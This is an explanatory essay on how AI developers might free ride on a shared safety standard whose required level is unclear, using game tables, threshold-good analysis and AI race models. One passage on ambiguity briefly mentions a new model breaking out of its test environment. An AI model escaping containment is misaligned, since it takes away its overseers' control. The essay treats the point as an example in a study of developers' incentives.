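# Free riding on a shared AI safety standard whose required level is unclear

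## Shared safety as a public good, and what it means for the required level to be unclear

In late September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary agreement with the White House on the safety of the most capable AI systems. Among other things, they promised "robust internal controls", as quoted in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The agreement does not specify how robust the controls must be.

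Controls of this kind take a company's money and time, and some of the benefit goes to its competitors, because a developer that prevents a disaster prevents it for everyone, including rivals that spent nothing. Economists call this kind of shared benefit a public good, and a well-known worry about public goods is that each party may leave the work to the others. The problem is less familiar when nobody can say how much work is enough. An unclear requirement might give each developer an excuse to stop early or a reason to do more than it otherwise would, depending partly on the way in which it is unclear.

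### How far AI safety is a public good

A public good is non-excludable, meaning that nobody can stop non-contributors from benefiting, and non-rival, meaning that one party's use leaves no less for the rest. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) applies this definition to public tests of AI systems. Whoever builds a good test pays for the experts' time, the validation and the checks that models haven't already seen the questions, but researchers, regulators and business customers all rely on the results.

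A contribution here means any burden a developer takes on to help meet the shared standard, such as testing, safeguards, disclosure or delay. Some contributions use up resources, as testing does, while others involve holding back, as when a company postpones a release.

Free riding means enjoying a good that others provide without contributing to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, a member of a group is tempted to free ride when its benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, it would probably lose more than it gained by contributing, and its decision has little effect on what the others do. If enough members give in to this temptation, the good may never be provided, so there can be a free rider problem even when nobody is free riding.

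The last of those conditions is doubtful for AI, because it suits a country of taxpayers better than a handful of companies that watch each other closely. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj describes the largest AI firms as "hostages of one another", because one firm's recklessness may push the others to follow. If that is right, one firm's restraint might also make restraint easier for the rest, so a developer deciding whether to hold back has to consider how its choice would affect its rivals.

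Free rider problems are a kind of collective action problem. In these problems, every member of a group would be better off if all of them did something than if none did, but their conflicting interests may leave them all with the worse result.

AI safety looks most like a public good when it prevents large accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares such accidents to the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. A similarly notorious AI accident could make the public lose trust in the entire industry and bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and interest. Companies that had tested carefully would suffer along with the one that had not. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical model of two competing AI firms, goes further and assumes that a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

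Elsewhere, safety fits the definition of a public good only loosely, because a developer recovers much of what it spends on safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how this happens. Customers who care about safety pay more for safer products, and a firm that releases a dangerous product loses reputation and can be made to pay by courts or regulators. The 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had both private and shared effects. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the hack, which also set off the safety push that brought six companies to the White House, most of them uninvolved in the incident.

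These private rewards are incomplete. Askell and colleagues point out that customers can rarely judge how safe a complex AI system is, so they cannot pay more for the safer one. Many of the people at risk are also not customers. They give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians who had no say in the purchase. Insurers might partly make up for this by charging careful developers less, but only if they cover AI, and *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes the industry pulling out.

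Even a purely selfish developer would do some safety work. The free rider problem concerns the work beyond that point, where the developer bears all of the extra cost but other companies get much of the extra benefit.

A second shortfall is easy to confuse with this one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that many AI harms fall on people and communities outside the industry, so companies have too little reason to prevent them. Even if developers cooperated perfectly and did as much as suited them as a group, they would still do too little for the public, which is outside that group. Free riding among developers is a narrower problem, in which they might do less than they would jointly prefer.

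### Three games

Game theorists represent situations like this with small tables. In the three tables here, two developers, A and B, each choose whether to contribute to a safety standard or withhold. Contributing subtracts 3 units from a developer's payoff in every table, and only the benefit that contributions produce varies. The numbers are invented, and each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second.

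In the Prisoner's Dilemma every contribution, whoever makes it, is worth 2 to each developer.

| | B contributes | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A withholds** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A ends up one unit better off by withholding, and the same is true for B. So both withhold and each gets 0, although each would have gotten 1 if both had contributed.

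AI developers may not be playing a public goods game. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a race in which players choose between safe and unsafe development each round. Within a round, a player always earns more by being unsafe. But two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players only 1 each, so neither is worse off within the round when both are unsafe, a structure theorists call Deadlock. The dilemma comes from the risk of ruin, which accumulates over the race. Over a full race, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin. Mutual safety is therefore the better outcome only if the chance of ruin exceeds 9/68, or about 13%. A developer that sincerely puts the risk at 5% would not see itself as a free rider, because by its estimate developers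 would gain nothing overall from mutual restraint.

In the assurance game, also called the stag hunt, a single contribution achieves nothing, but two together are worth 4 to each developer.

| | B contributes | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 1, 1 | −3, 0 |
| **A withholds** | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

The second name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each could catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a similar eighteenth-century example from David Hume, in which two neighbours want to drain a shared meadow and each can see that the project will collapse if he fails to do his part. Neither has any reason to cheat a partner who will do the work, but each may doubt that the other will do it. If A thinks B will contribute with probability *p*, then contributing gives A an expected *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−3), or 4*p*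 − 3, compared with a certain 0 for withholding. A should therefore contribute if *p* is above three quarters. This is a coordination problem, because each party does better by contributing if enough others contribute, and the difficulty is to settle on the same outcome.

Askell and colleagues consider the stag hunt easier to solve than the Prisoner's Dilemma. They also note that repeating a Prisoner's Dilemma can make it resemble a stag hunt, because a company that cheats can expect retaliation in later rounds.

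In chicken, the first contribution does most of the good. It is worth 4 to each developer, and a second one adds only 1.

| | B contributes | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **A withholds** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In a game of Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. Here, A would most like B to do the safety work, but would rather do it alone than go without. If A thinks B will contribute with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 1 + *p* from contributing and 4*p* from withholding, so A should contribute only if *p* is below one third. The more A trusts B to do the work, the less reason A has to do any. Askell and colleagues note this exception in their footnotes. Their main argument, that trust between developers helps, assumes that the developers are not playing Chicken.

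The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes chicken as a collective action problem but not a free rider problem. That seems right for the two drivers, who produce nothing. It is harder to accept when the payoffs come from safety work, because a developer that gets a payoff of 4 while its rival does the work is clearly free riding.

Contributing costs 3 in all three games, which differ in how much safety a contribution adds and how many contributions are enough. If two are needed, the developers are in a stag hunt. If one is nearly enough, they are in chicken. If every contribution helps equally and there is no level to reach, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A developer that does not know the required level may therefore not know which game it is in, or how to respond if it expects its rival to contribute. That expectation is a reason to contribute in a stag hunt but a reason to hold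 back in chicken.

### Four ways for the level to be unclear

"The required level" can mean either the level a written standard sets or the level that would in fact prevent the disaster. The two can differ, because a standard can be exact and still too weak. Either level can be indeterminate, which here means uncertain, ambiguous, vague or not yet settled.

The simplest case is threshold uncertainty, in which there is a sharp threshold whose location is unknown, but the probability of each possible location is known. Real cases in AI rarely meet these conditions. Suppose an outside evaluator passes a model only if its safeguards block a certain share of attacks. The evaluator keeps the pass mark secret, but developers know from earlier rounds that it is 95% half of the time and 99% the other half. They can then work out how much an extra month of safety work would raise their chance of passing.

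Under ambiguity, in the economists' sense, the threshold is still sharp, but nobody has probabilities for where it lies. One example is the amount of containment needed to stop a particular new model from breaking out of its test environment. A given set of measures will either hold or fail, so some minimum would presumably be enough. But because the model is new, there is no long record of similar models from which to calculate a frequency. Askell and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the capacity to measure the expected harms of particular AI systems was extremely limited. Testing has improved since then, but the systems being tested have also changed a great deal. A developer can make up a number, but another developer with the same evidence can make up a very different one, and neither has strong grounds for rejecting the other's.

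The required level can also be unclear because the standard is vague. An earlier set of voluntary commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), described "robust red-teaming" as essential (red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses). Ten thousand hours of attacks by outside specialists would clearly count as robust for most models, and one afternoon's work by two interns would not, but some levels of contribution in between neither clearly meet nor clearly fail the standard. Suppose a company spent 400 hours. An observer could know exactly who did the testing, what they tried and what they found, and still have no answer to whether it was robust. No further fact about the testing would settle the question, whereas a secret pass mark could be found by looking at the evaluator's files.

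Borderline cases give rise to an old puzzle, the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap. Take one grain of sand away from a heap and a heap remains. That sounds undeniable, for any heap. But apply it often enough and a single grain is still a heap. The same thing happens with testing:

1. Ten thousand hours of red-teaming is robust.
2. If some number of hours is robust, then one hour less is robust too.
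3. So, after ten thousand steps, no red-teaming at all is robust.

The conclusion is absurd and the first premise is fine, so the second premise is the one left to reject. But rejecting it means accepting that at some exact point, a single hour makes the difference between robust testing and testing that falls short. The meaning of "robust" doesn't seem to set such a point. Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong, and some hold that the word does have an exact boundary, but that nobody can know where it is.

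Askell and colleagues' own definitions are vague. They count a system as responsibly developed if its risks are at levels "most people would consider tolerable", and for convenience they treat this as yes-or-no while granting that it comes in degrees. They also concede that, where agreements are unclear, there may be no "bright line" between keeping one and breaking it. The three tables above have the same weakness, because their separate rows for "contributes" and "withholds" require a line between the two that a vague standard does not provide.

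Finally, the required level may not be settled yet, or may keep changing. Where the July 2023 commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. The threshold therefore rose whenever any company released a stronger model. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023) instead tied the scope to each company's own most advanced model. If a company releases a model that beats its own previous best but still trails the leaders, only the September wording covers it.

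The required level of safety can change over time and still be predictable. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the safe level of capability rises at a constant rate, whatever the two firms do, and the risk of disaster grows as the leading firm's system gets further above it. A firm could in principle plan around that. Planning is harder when the level depends on a decision that nobody has made yet. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, points out that the 2026 agreement refers loosely to future "laws or regulations". No legislature has written those laws, so firms can't look up what they will require. Developers may also influence the requirements, because lawmakers often start from what the industry already does. A company that tests heavily now may raise the level that a later law requires of every company, including itself.

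"Robust internal controls" is unclear in most of these ways at once. "Robust" is vague, so some sets of controls will neither clearly qualify nor clearly fail. How strong the controls would have to be to contain a given model is an empirical question, and at present nobody can put reliable odds on the answer, which will probably be different for next year's models. Nobody has settled who decides whether controls qualify, either. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), companies can apparently choose their own evaluators, so two companies could submit identical controls and get opposite verdicts. If the evaluators built up a record, a company might learn the odds of passing with each, and that part of the problem would again be threshold uncertainty.

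The remedies therefore differ. Research can narrow down what a model's containment requires, but it cannot find the exact boundary of "robust" if the word has none. A rule could replace the word with a number, such as 2,000 hours of outside testing for each new model. Every developer would then know whether it had complied, but not whether 2,000 hours was enough.

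## The argument that withholding is best whatever the others do

Suppose a rule did demand 2,000 hours of outside testing for each new model, and suppose everyone agreed that this would be enough to keep the industry safe. A developer might still prefer to leave the testing to its rivals. The standard argument for doing so is short:

1. Either the other developers will provide enough safety or they won't.
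2. One developer's contribution does not change which of these happens.
3. Contributing costs that developer something.
4. So the developer does better to withhold in either case.

If the other developers provide the safety, a developer that withholds benefits without contributing. If they don't, it avoids making a contribution that would have achieved nothing. Game theorists say one option dominates another if it is better for the chooser whatever the others do, and here withholding dominates contributing. A developer that accepts the argument doesn't need to predict what its rivals will do, so their promises won't change its decision.

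If the argument's premises held wherever the required level might lie, a self-interested developer would withhold whether that level was written as "2,000 hours" or "robust", and the vaguer wording could do no extra damage. An unclear level can change such a developer's choice only where at least one premise fails.

### Five developers

Take five developers, and let each contribution cost its maker 1 and give 0.6 to every developer, including the one that made it. A single developer's payoffs are then:

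| Other developers contributing | If it contributes | If it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

A contribution of 1 unit produces 3 units of benefit, but 2.4 of those go to rivals and only 0.6 returns to the contributor. Withholding therefore leaves each participant 0.4 better off, whatever the others do. But if all five withhold, each gets 0, although each would get 2 if all contributed.

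The example differs from the numbered argument in that a contribution always does some good. Withholding dominates only because the contributor gives up 1 and gets back 0.6. This version is probably more realistic for a lot of safety work, since a team that finds and publishes a flaw in a common safeguard makes everyone a little safer, however much the others do. It is also harder to refute, because the developer already knows that its contribution matters and still does better by withholding. Contributing would be the better choice only if the developer also got a private return of more than 0.4.

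### Whether one contribution changes anything

The claim that a single contribution changes nothing is most plausible in a large group. Hume contrasted the two neighbours and their meadow with a thousand people attempting the same job, each of whom "seeks a pretext to free himself of the trouble and expense". The economist Mancur Olson built on this in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the first book-length study of the free rider problem. Olson argued that the problem gets worse as groups grow, so small, tightly knit interest groups tend to win out over large, loose ones.

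If a fixed benefit has to be split, each member's share shrinks as the group grows. The 3 units from a contribution would come to 1.5 each for two developers, which is more than a developer gives up by contributing, but only 0.003 each for a thousand. Safety is non-rival, so it isn't divided this way. Group size also affects whether anyone notices a shirker. The encyclopedia cites experiments in which the wish for other people's good opinion, normally a reason to contribute, weakens in bigger groups. This effect does apply to AI, where it favours contributing, because with five or six leading developers a missing contribution is easy to notice if anyone can tell what counts as a contribution.

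Five developers are therefore a long way from Olson's large group. With so few, a contribution can also be pivotal, meaning that the threshold would not be reached without it. If safety needs three contributions and two rivals are making theirs, the third developer decides whether there is any safety at all, and the claim that it changes nothing is simply false. (The claim also resembles the sorites premise that one hour of testing never matters, and the political theorist Richard Tuck has made much of the resemblance.)

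When that claim fails, withholding is no longer a dominant strategy, but the free rider problem may remain. The encyclopedia's example is a police force. Someone living among millions of taxpayers has a reason to dodge the tax. If there were no police, the same person might join a local vigilante group, since security is important and a small group can make a real difference to it. So the best choice depends on what the others do, but the police force still has trouble with free riders.

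Something similar happens to the five developers if the first contribution is worth 1.5 to each of them and every later one is worth 0.6. A developer that expects nobody else to contribute gains 0.5 by contributing, so the dominance argument fails. Once it has contributed, however, the other four do better by withholding. They end up with 1.5 each and the lone contributor with 0.5, although all five would have had 2.9 if everyone had contributed.

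The premise is strongest when a developer expects its rivals to be reckless. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, as one in which the shared catastrophe doesn't affect either side's choice. If ruin is equally likely whether or not a developer holds back, only the fear of coming second influences its decision. The economist Wioletta Dziuda argues in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was racing, so the firm loses nothing by trying to win.

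But the catastrophe cancels out of the comparison only if the developer's own choice doesn't affect the risk. In the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each player decides how loosely to restrict a technology, and a catastrophe happens if the loosest player passes some unknown critical level. Safety is therefore a "weakest-link" good, because the least careful player sets the risk for everyone. If a rival has already dropped all its safeguards, one developer's caution protects nobody and lowers its own chance of winning. But if all the developers keep the same strict safeguards, any one of them can raise the risk for all by loosening its own. Universal recklessness is always an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing course alone. Universal restraint can be one too, provided that the player who most wants to win would not gain by breaking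 away. So a developer still has to predict what its rivals will do, which the dominance argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

### What a contribution costs its maker

Almost any safety work costs something, since somebody has to pay for it, but the argument holds only if that cost is larger than what the developer gets back privately. Customers, courts and reputation already return some of the cost, as Askell and colleagues describe. In the five-developer example, a private return of 0.5 would be enough to make every developer contribute out of self-interest.

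Olson's remedy was to attach private benefits to participation. A union, for example, can offer its members cheaper insurance, so that people join for the discount and produce the common good as a by-product.

Companies tend to earn private returns on safety that customers and regulators can see. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the paper by Askell and colleagues, describes a hypothetical company that sells software for drones. The software's failure rate satisfies the regulator, but a feature that supposedly explains its decisions is misleading, and the company knows the feature reassures people more than it informs them. Regulators lack the expertise to notice. The company therefore earns a private return from the appearance of safety, which is cheaper to produce than actual safety.

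Askell and colleagues also assume that companies care only about profit. They don't believe this, but adopt it as a kind of worst case, and they point out that employees at technology companies have shown concern for the social effects of their work. But some motives other than profit discourage contributing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "sucker effect", in which people hold back because they resent others exploiting their work. Someone who feels this strongly enough may refuse to contribute even when contributing would benefit them.

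### How rivalry raises the cost

So far, the only burden of contributing has been the work itself. If that work also delays a product, customers may go to a competitor, and such a delay hurts the contributing developer far more than it hurts the industry.

Suppose that in the five-developer example, each developer that contributes also loses 0.8 in business to the other four, who gain 0.2 each. A contributor now gives up 1.8 and gets back 0.6, so withholding is better by 1.2 instead of 0.4. If all five contribute, each developer's lost business is offset by what it gains from the others, and each still ends up with 2. Rivalry therefore triples the gain from withholding without making mutual contribution any less valuable. A private return of 0.5 from contributing would have solved the problem before, but it is now well below the 1.2 gained by withholding.

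Models of this effect in AI go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first AI, which they expect to be enormously powerful. Safety precautions slow a team down, and the winning team's precautions determine whether there is a disaster. The outcome depends heavily on enmity, which is how much a team minds losing to a rival. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) reuses this set-up and gives a team a payoff of 1 for winning safely and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the enmity. If a disaster is worth 0, a team with no enmity has no reason to cut corners, and a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. A team with an enmity of 0.4 would rather win with a 30% chance of disaster than see a perfectly careful rival win, because the first is worth 0.7 and the second 0.6.

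*Racing to the precipice* finds that more teams and greater enmity between them can both make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, it finds that the danger also rises as the teams learn more about each other.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI. The firms believe that being first is extremely valuable and that unsafe AGI could be catastrophic. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the risk of doom if someone reaches AGI rises. Past a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. More resources per firm always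 bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms they can also make it safer, because some of the extra resources go to safety.

This suggests that a more concentrated industry would be safer, and the Harris School of Public Policy article quotes Dziuda recommending policies that limit the number of competitors. But in Polborn's own model from the year before, a single developer is the safest case, two rivals can be the most dangerous, and further rivals reduce recklessness, because in a crowded contest a slightly looser safeguard is less likely to change who wins. Suppose a player values winning half as much as avoiding a catastrophe, and its chance of winning is proportional to its strength. By his formula, its incentive to loosen safeguards is then 0.10 with two players, 0.073 with five and 0.043 with ten. The same formula implies that if a player values winning more than avoiding a catastrophe,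 a third player increases this incentive before further players reduce it.

In the 2025 model, safeguards use no resources, and only the least strict player's safeguards matter. In the 2026 model, every firm has a budget, and whatever it spends on speed it can't spend on safety. Testing and security work seem closer to the 2026 model, while withholding a dangerous feature seems closer to the 2025 model. A merger between two of three leading labs could therefore increase or reduce safety, depending partly on which kind of contribution is in short supply.

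Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the effect of free riding from that of rivalry. Gan considers three labs that each choose how much computing power to put into making AI more capable, where faster progress leaves less time for safety research to build up. The paper then asks how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the accumulated danger before a lab would accept it. Under a common rule that binds all three labs, a reduction of 0.25% is enough. Free riding raises this to 0.75% for a lab acting alone, because the lab bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. Rivalry adds another 7.5 percentage points, because the lab also loses ground in the contest for customers with every month it waits, and this brings the total to about 8.3%.

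In the main scenario, the racing labs get through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, that stretch takes 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. Removing only the contest lowers the chance from 75% to 12%, and removing only the free riding lowers it to 33%. These reductions add up to more than the full drop from 75% to 6% because the two effects multiply. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger will accept three times as much of it for any given advantage over its rivals.

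The percentages follow from assumed inputs and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the model's labs would use half their computing power for capability research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the contest accounts for less of the gap, but removing the contest first still closes 69% of the gap. The multiplication doesn't depend on those inputs, and it limits what remedies that address free riding alone can achieve.

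Gan's results also matter for deciding what a safety standard should count as a contribution. If every lab had to put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, the labs would race harder, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. The White House agreement of September 2026 provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so Gan expects the labs to race as fast as before.

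### When rivals can see and respond

The dominance argument assumes that each developer chooses once, without seeing what the others do, but real developers can watch a rival for a month before deciding. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. If they meant it, withholding is not their best option in every case.

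In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote that exchange and build a model around it. Two firms develop a technology until they choose to stop permanently, and the more advanced firm creates all the risk. Suppose another month of work would raise a firm's future profits by 2% if its rival stood still, but would carry a 3% chance of ending those profits. If the rival has stopped, the firm should stop too. If the rival will continue regardless, stopping leaves the firm exposed to the same danger and also puts it behind, so it should continue. If the chance of disaster were only 1%, continuing would again be best whatever the rival did.

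When the firms can observe each other perfectly, both stop no later than the point at which the risk overtakes the gain. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and will also want to stop, since it would be the only one left. But if a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a long delay, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. With a shorter delay, both eventually stop, but each would rather wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and so free ride on the other's risk in going first.

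Trust also matters because a firm may suspect that its rival is the type that never stops. If the suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in ruin. When trust is moderate, Fudenberg and Koh find that better monitoring can initially do harm, since a firm then loses less by waiting for the other side.

Their later model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets firms pause and restart. It considers only simple equilibria, in which firms respond to the current situation and not to how it arose. When the risk of disaster is low, the only such equilibrium is racing. When the risk is high, the only one is pacing, in which the leader holds back to let safety research catch up. In between, either can happen, and faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain because it makes cheating on a slowdown more tempting. A firm that can build up capabilities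 internally before its rival sees them can get further ahead before the rival responds.

A developer that could move first would still have to guess how its rivals would respond. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm that convincingly commits to caution can lead its competitors to slow down too. Gan finds that, with three labs, a slight slowdown by one makes the others slow down if the prize for winning is worth more than three times what a lab keeps whether or not it wins, and speed up if it is worth less. Even when rivals slow down, they do so only partly, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone.

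In all of these models, a firm that gets accurate news of its rival can tell whether the rival has kept the bargain, because stopping and slowing down are clear changes in speed. A rival whose testing is a borderline case of "robust" is harder to respond to, because it has neither clearly kept nor clearly broken the bargain.

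## When the required level is known

If every developer knew exactly how much safety work was enough, the group would clearly have either done enough or not. Economists call the simplest version of this a threshold good, or step good. A group gets all of the good once its total contributions reach a certain level and none of it below that level, and contributions above the level add nothing. *Does the Endowment of Contributors Make a Difference in Threshold Public Games?* (Alberti and Cartwright, 2010) gives the example of a university that needs £40 million for a new music centre and gets no centre if it raises only £39 million.

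In the earlier example, each contribution was worth 0.6 to each of the five developers, so there was no threshold to reach. Suppose contributing still costs 1, but now at least three of the five must contribute to meet a safety standard, which is worth 3 to each developer. If fewer contribute, nobody benefits and the contributors don't get their money back.

| Other developers contributing | If it contributes | If it withholds |
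|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |

Withholding is not a dominant option, because it would have to be better in all five rows and is better in only four. When exactly two others contribute, the developer's own contribution decides whether the required level is reached, and withholding leaves the developer 2 units worse off.

Only two of the six possible totals are stable, in the sense that no developer would gain by switching alone:

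| Number contributing | Would anyone gain by switching? | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No. A lone contributor would pay 1 for nothing. | Yes |
| 1 | Yes. The contributor would save 1 by stopping. | No |
| 2 | Yes. Either contributor would save 1 by stopping, and any of the other three would gain 2 by joining. | No |
| 3 | No. A contributor that stopped would fall from 2 to 0, and a withholder that joined would fall from 3 to 2. | Yes |
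| 4 | Yes. Any contributor would save 1 by stopping. | No |
| 5 | Yes. Any contributor would save 1 by stopping. | No |

So either exactly three developers contribute or none do. The three can be any of ten possible trios, and each trio gives the group its maximum total payoff of 12 (benefits of 15 minus costs of 3). The other two developers free ride, but this doesn't weaken the standard, and their contributions would have been wasted. McBride (2003) notes that a known threshold always allows an efficient equilibrium like this one, whereas uncertainty about the threshold can raise or lower participation, depending on how much the good is worth.

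### Choosing the three

The developers now have a coordination problem, which is partly a matter of trust. Suppose A, B and C agree to contribute, while D and E make clear they won't. C gains 2 by contributing if A and B both keep their word, and loses 1 otherwise. C should therefore contribute if it thinks the chance that both will do so is above one third. If A and B are equally reliable and decide independently, each must be at least 58% likely to contribute.

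In general, a player should contribute if the chance of being pivotal is greater than the cost of contributing divided by the value of success. This rule also gives the three-quarters cut-off in the two-player stag hunt. When the standard is more valuable or less costly, players can trust each other less and still have reason to contribute.

The developers also have to decide who will be in the trio. Members get 2 and outsiders get 3, so everyone would rather be outside. The problem is milder if they can divide the work. Suppose that the standard requires 6,000 hours of testing in total, and each member of the trio would do 2,000. All five developers could instead do 1,200 hours each and get 2.4 each. Nobody would gain by doing less, because the standard would fail if the total fell short at all. But many unequal splits are stable for the same reason, and a developer might hold out for one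 that favours it.

Hampton (1987), in *Free-Rider Problems in the Production of Collective Goods*, objected to treating every free rider problem as a Prisoner's Dilemma. She argued that the structure depends on the type of good, and that step goods lead to a "battle of the sexes", a game in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different ways of doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Thomas Hobbes's political theory, where everyone would be better off under some sovereign than in a civil war, but different candidates suit different citizens. Hampton thought players would reach a good outcome more easily in this game than in a Prisoner's Dilemma or chicken, so free riding on step goods should be less tempting than people had supposed.

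Sollars (2003) objects that Hampton never specifies a condition that clearly separates her examples from chicken. The five developers show why this is difficult. Suppose A and B will certainly contribute and C certainly won't, so either D or E must be the third:

| | E contributes | E withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **D contributes** | 2, 2 | 2, 3 |
| **D withholds** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game in the table is on the border between chicken and battle of the sexes, because a fourth contribution neither helps nor hurts the other three contributors. If it reduced their work, the game would be chicken. If D and E interfered with each other when both contributed, and the standard failed as a result, it would be a battle of the sexes. In either game, D could announce that it has already spent next year's testing budget on something else. E would then have to choose between contributing and having no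 standard, and would do best to contribute. But E can make the same announcement, and if both do so at once, the standard fails. Sollars therefore seems right that a threshold doesn't remove the temptation to free ride, even though it refutes the argument that withholding is always best.

### When nobody has a fixed role

Developers may have to decide without knowing who else will contribute. Palfrey and Rosenthal's *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods* (1984) is the standard analysis of this situation. It considers both equilibria with fixed roles and "mixed" equilibria, in which each player contributes with some probability. These probabilities can represent companies' uncertainty about each other, even though companies don't set their safety budgets at random.

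Suppose each of a developer's four rivals contributes independently with probability *p*. The chance that exactly two contribute is 6*p*²(1 − *p*)². By the rule above, the developer should contribute if this chance exceeds one third, which happens when *p* is between about 38% and 62%. Below that range, too few rivals will probably join, and above it, enough will probably join without this developer. So as the developer's trust in its rivals grows, it first has more reason to contribute, as in a stag hunt, and later more reason to hold back, as in chicken.

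If each of the other four developers contributes with probability 62%, a developer does equally well by contributing or not, so all five contributing with that probability is an equilibrium. They then meet the standard about 72% of the time. Exactly three contribute in 34% of cases, four or five in 37%, and too few in the remaining 28%. The average payoff is about 1.5 each, compared with 2.4 when exactly three always contribute.

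The 38% figure is also an equilibrium, but it is a tipping point. If people become slightly more confident that others will contribute, contributing becomes the better choice and participation climbs towards 62%, while a slight loss of confidence makes it fall towards zero. *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) describes the same pattern for any threshold that needs more than one contributor but not everyone.

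They also prove that, if the threshold stays fixed, the best mixed equilibrium becomes less likely to meet the standard as the group grows. With a sixth developer in the example, the chance of success falls from 72% to about 58%. With a seventh, no value of *p* makes a developer pivotal often enough to justify contributing, and the only equilibrium in which all seven behave alike is one where nobody contributes. Failure becomes more likely because each developer has more reason to expect others to contribute. This is a version of Palfrey and Rosenthal's finding that mixed equilibria "disappear" in large groups. An equilibrium with exactly three contributors still exists however large the group is, so agreeing on roles in advance matters more as the industry grows.

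Palfrey and Rosenthal compare this game with one in which contributors get their money back if the group misses the threshold. The refund protects contributors from losing money on a failed effort, but each developer may still hope that others will pay. In the five-developer example, the tipping point disappears, and contributing is the better choice whenever *p* is above zero and below two thirds. The probability of contributing in the mixed equilibrium rises from 62% to 67%, and the chance of meeting the standard rises from 72% to 79%. The ten trios remain stable, as does the outcome in which nobody contributes, because a lone contributor would get its money back and be no better off.

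A developer can't recover the months it spends on testing, but promising to start only when enough others have signed up has a similar effect.

### What happens in experiments

People often miss a threshold even when they know it, though in theory they should be able to reach it. Alberti and Cartwright, citing a 2000 review of laboratory studies by Croson and Marks, report that groups typically succeed only about 40% to 60% of the time.

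Croson and Marks found that success depends on the "step return", the good's total value to the group divided by the total contribution it requires. In the five-developer example, the step return is 15 ÷ 3, or 5. Groups with higher step returns contributed more and succeeded more often. Refunds significantly raised the success rate, as the theory predicts. Larger groups did worse, as did groups whose members had to make all-or-nothing contributions, perhaps because they couldn't split the cost equally. Groups that could talk beforehand did better, but that result came from two treatments in a single study.

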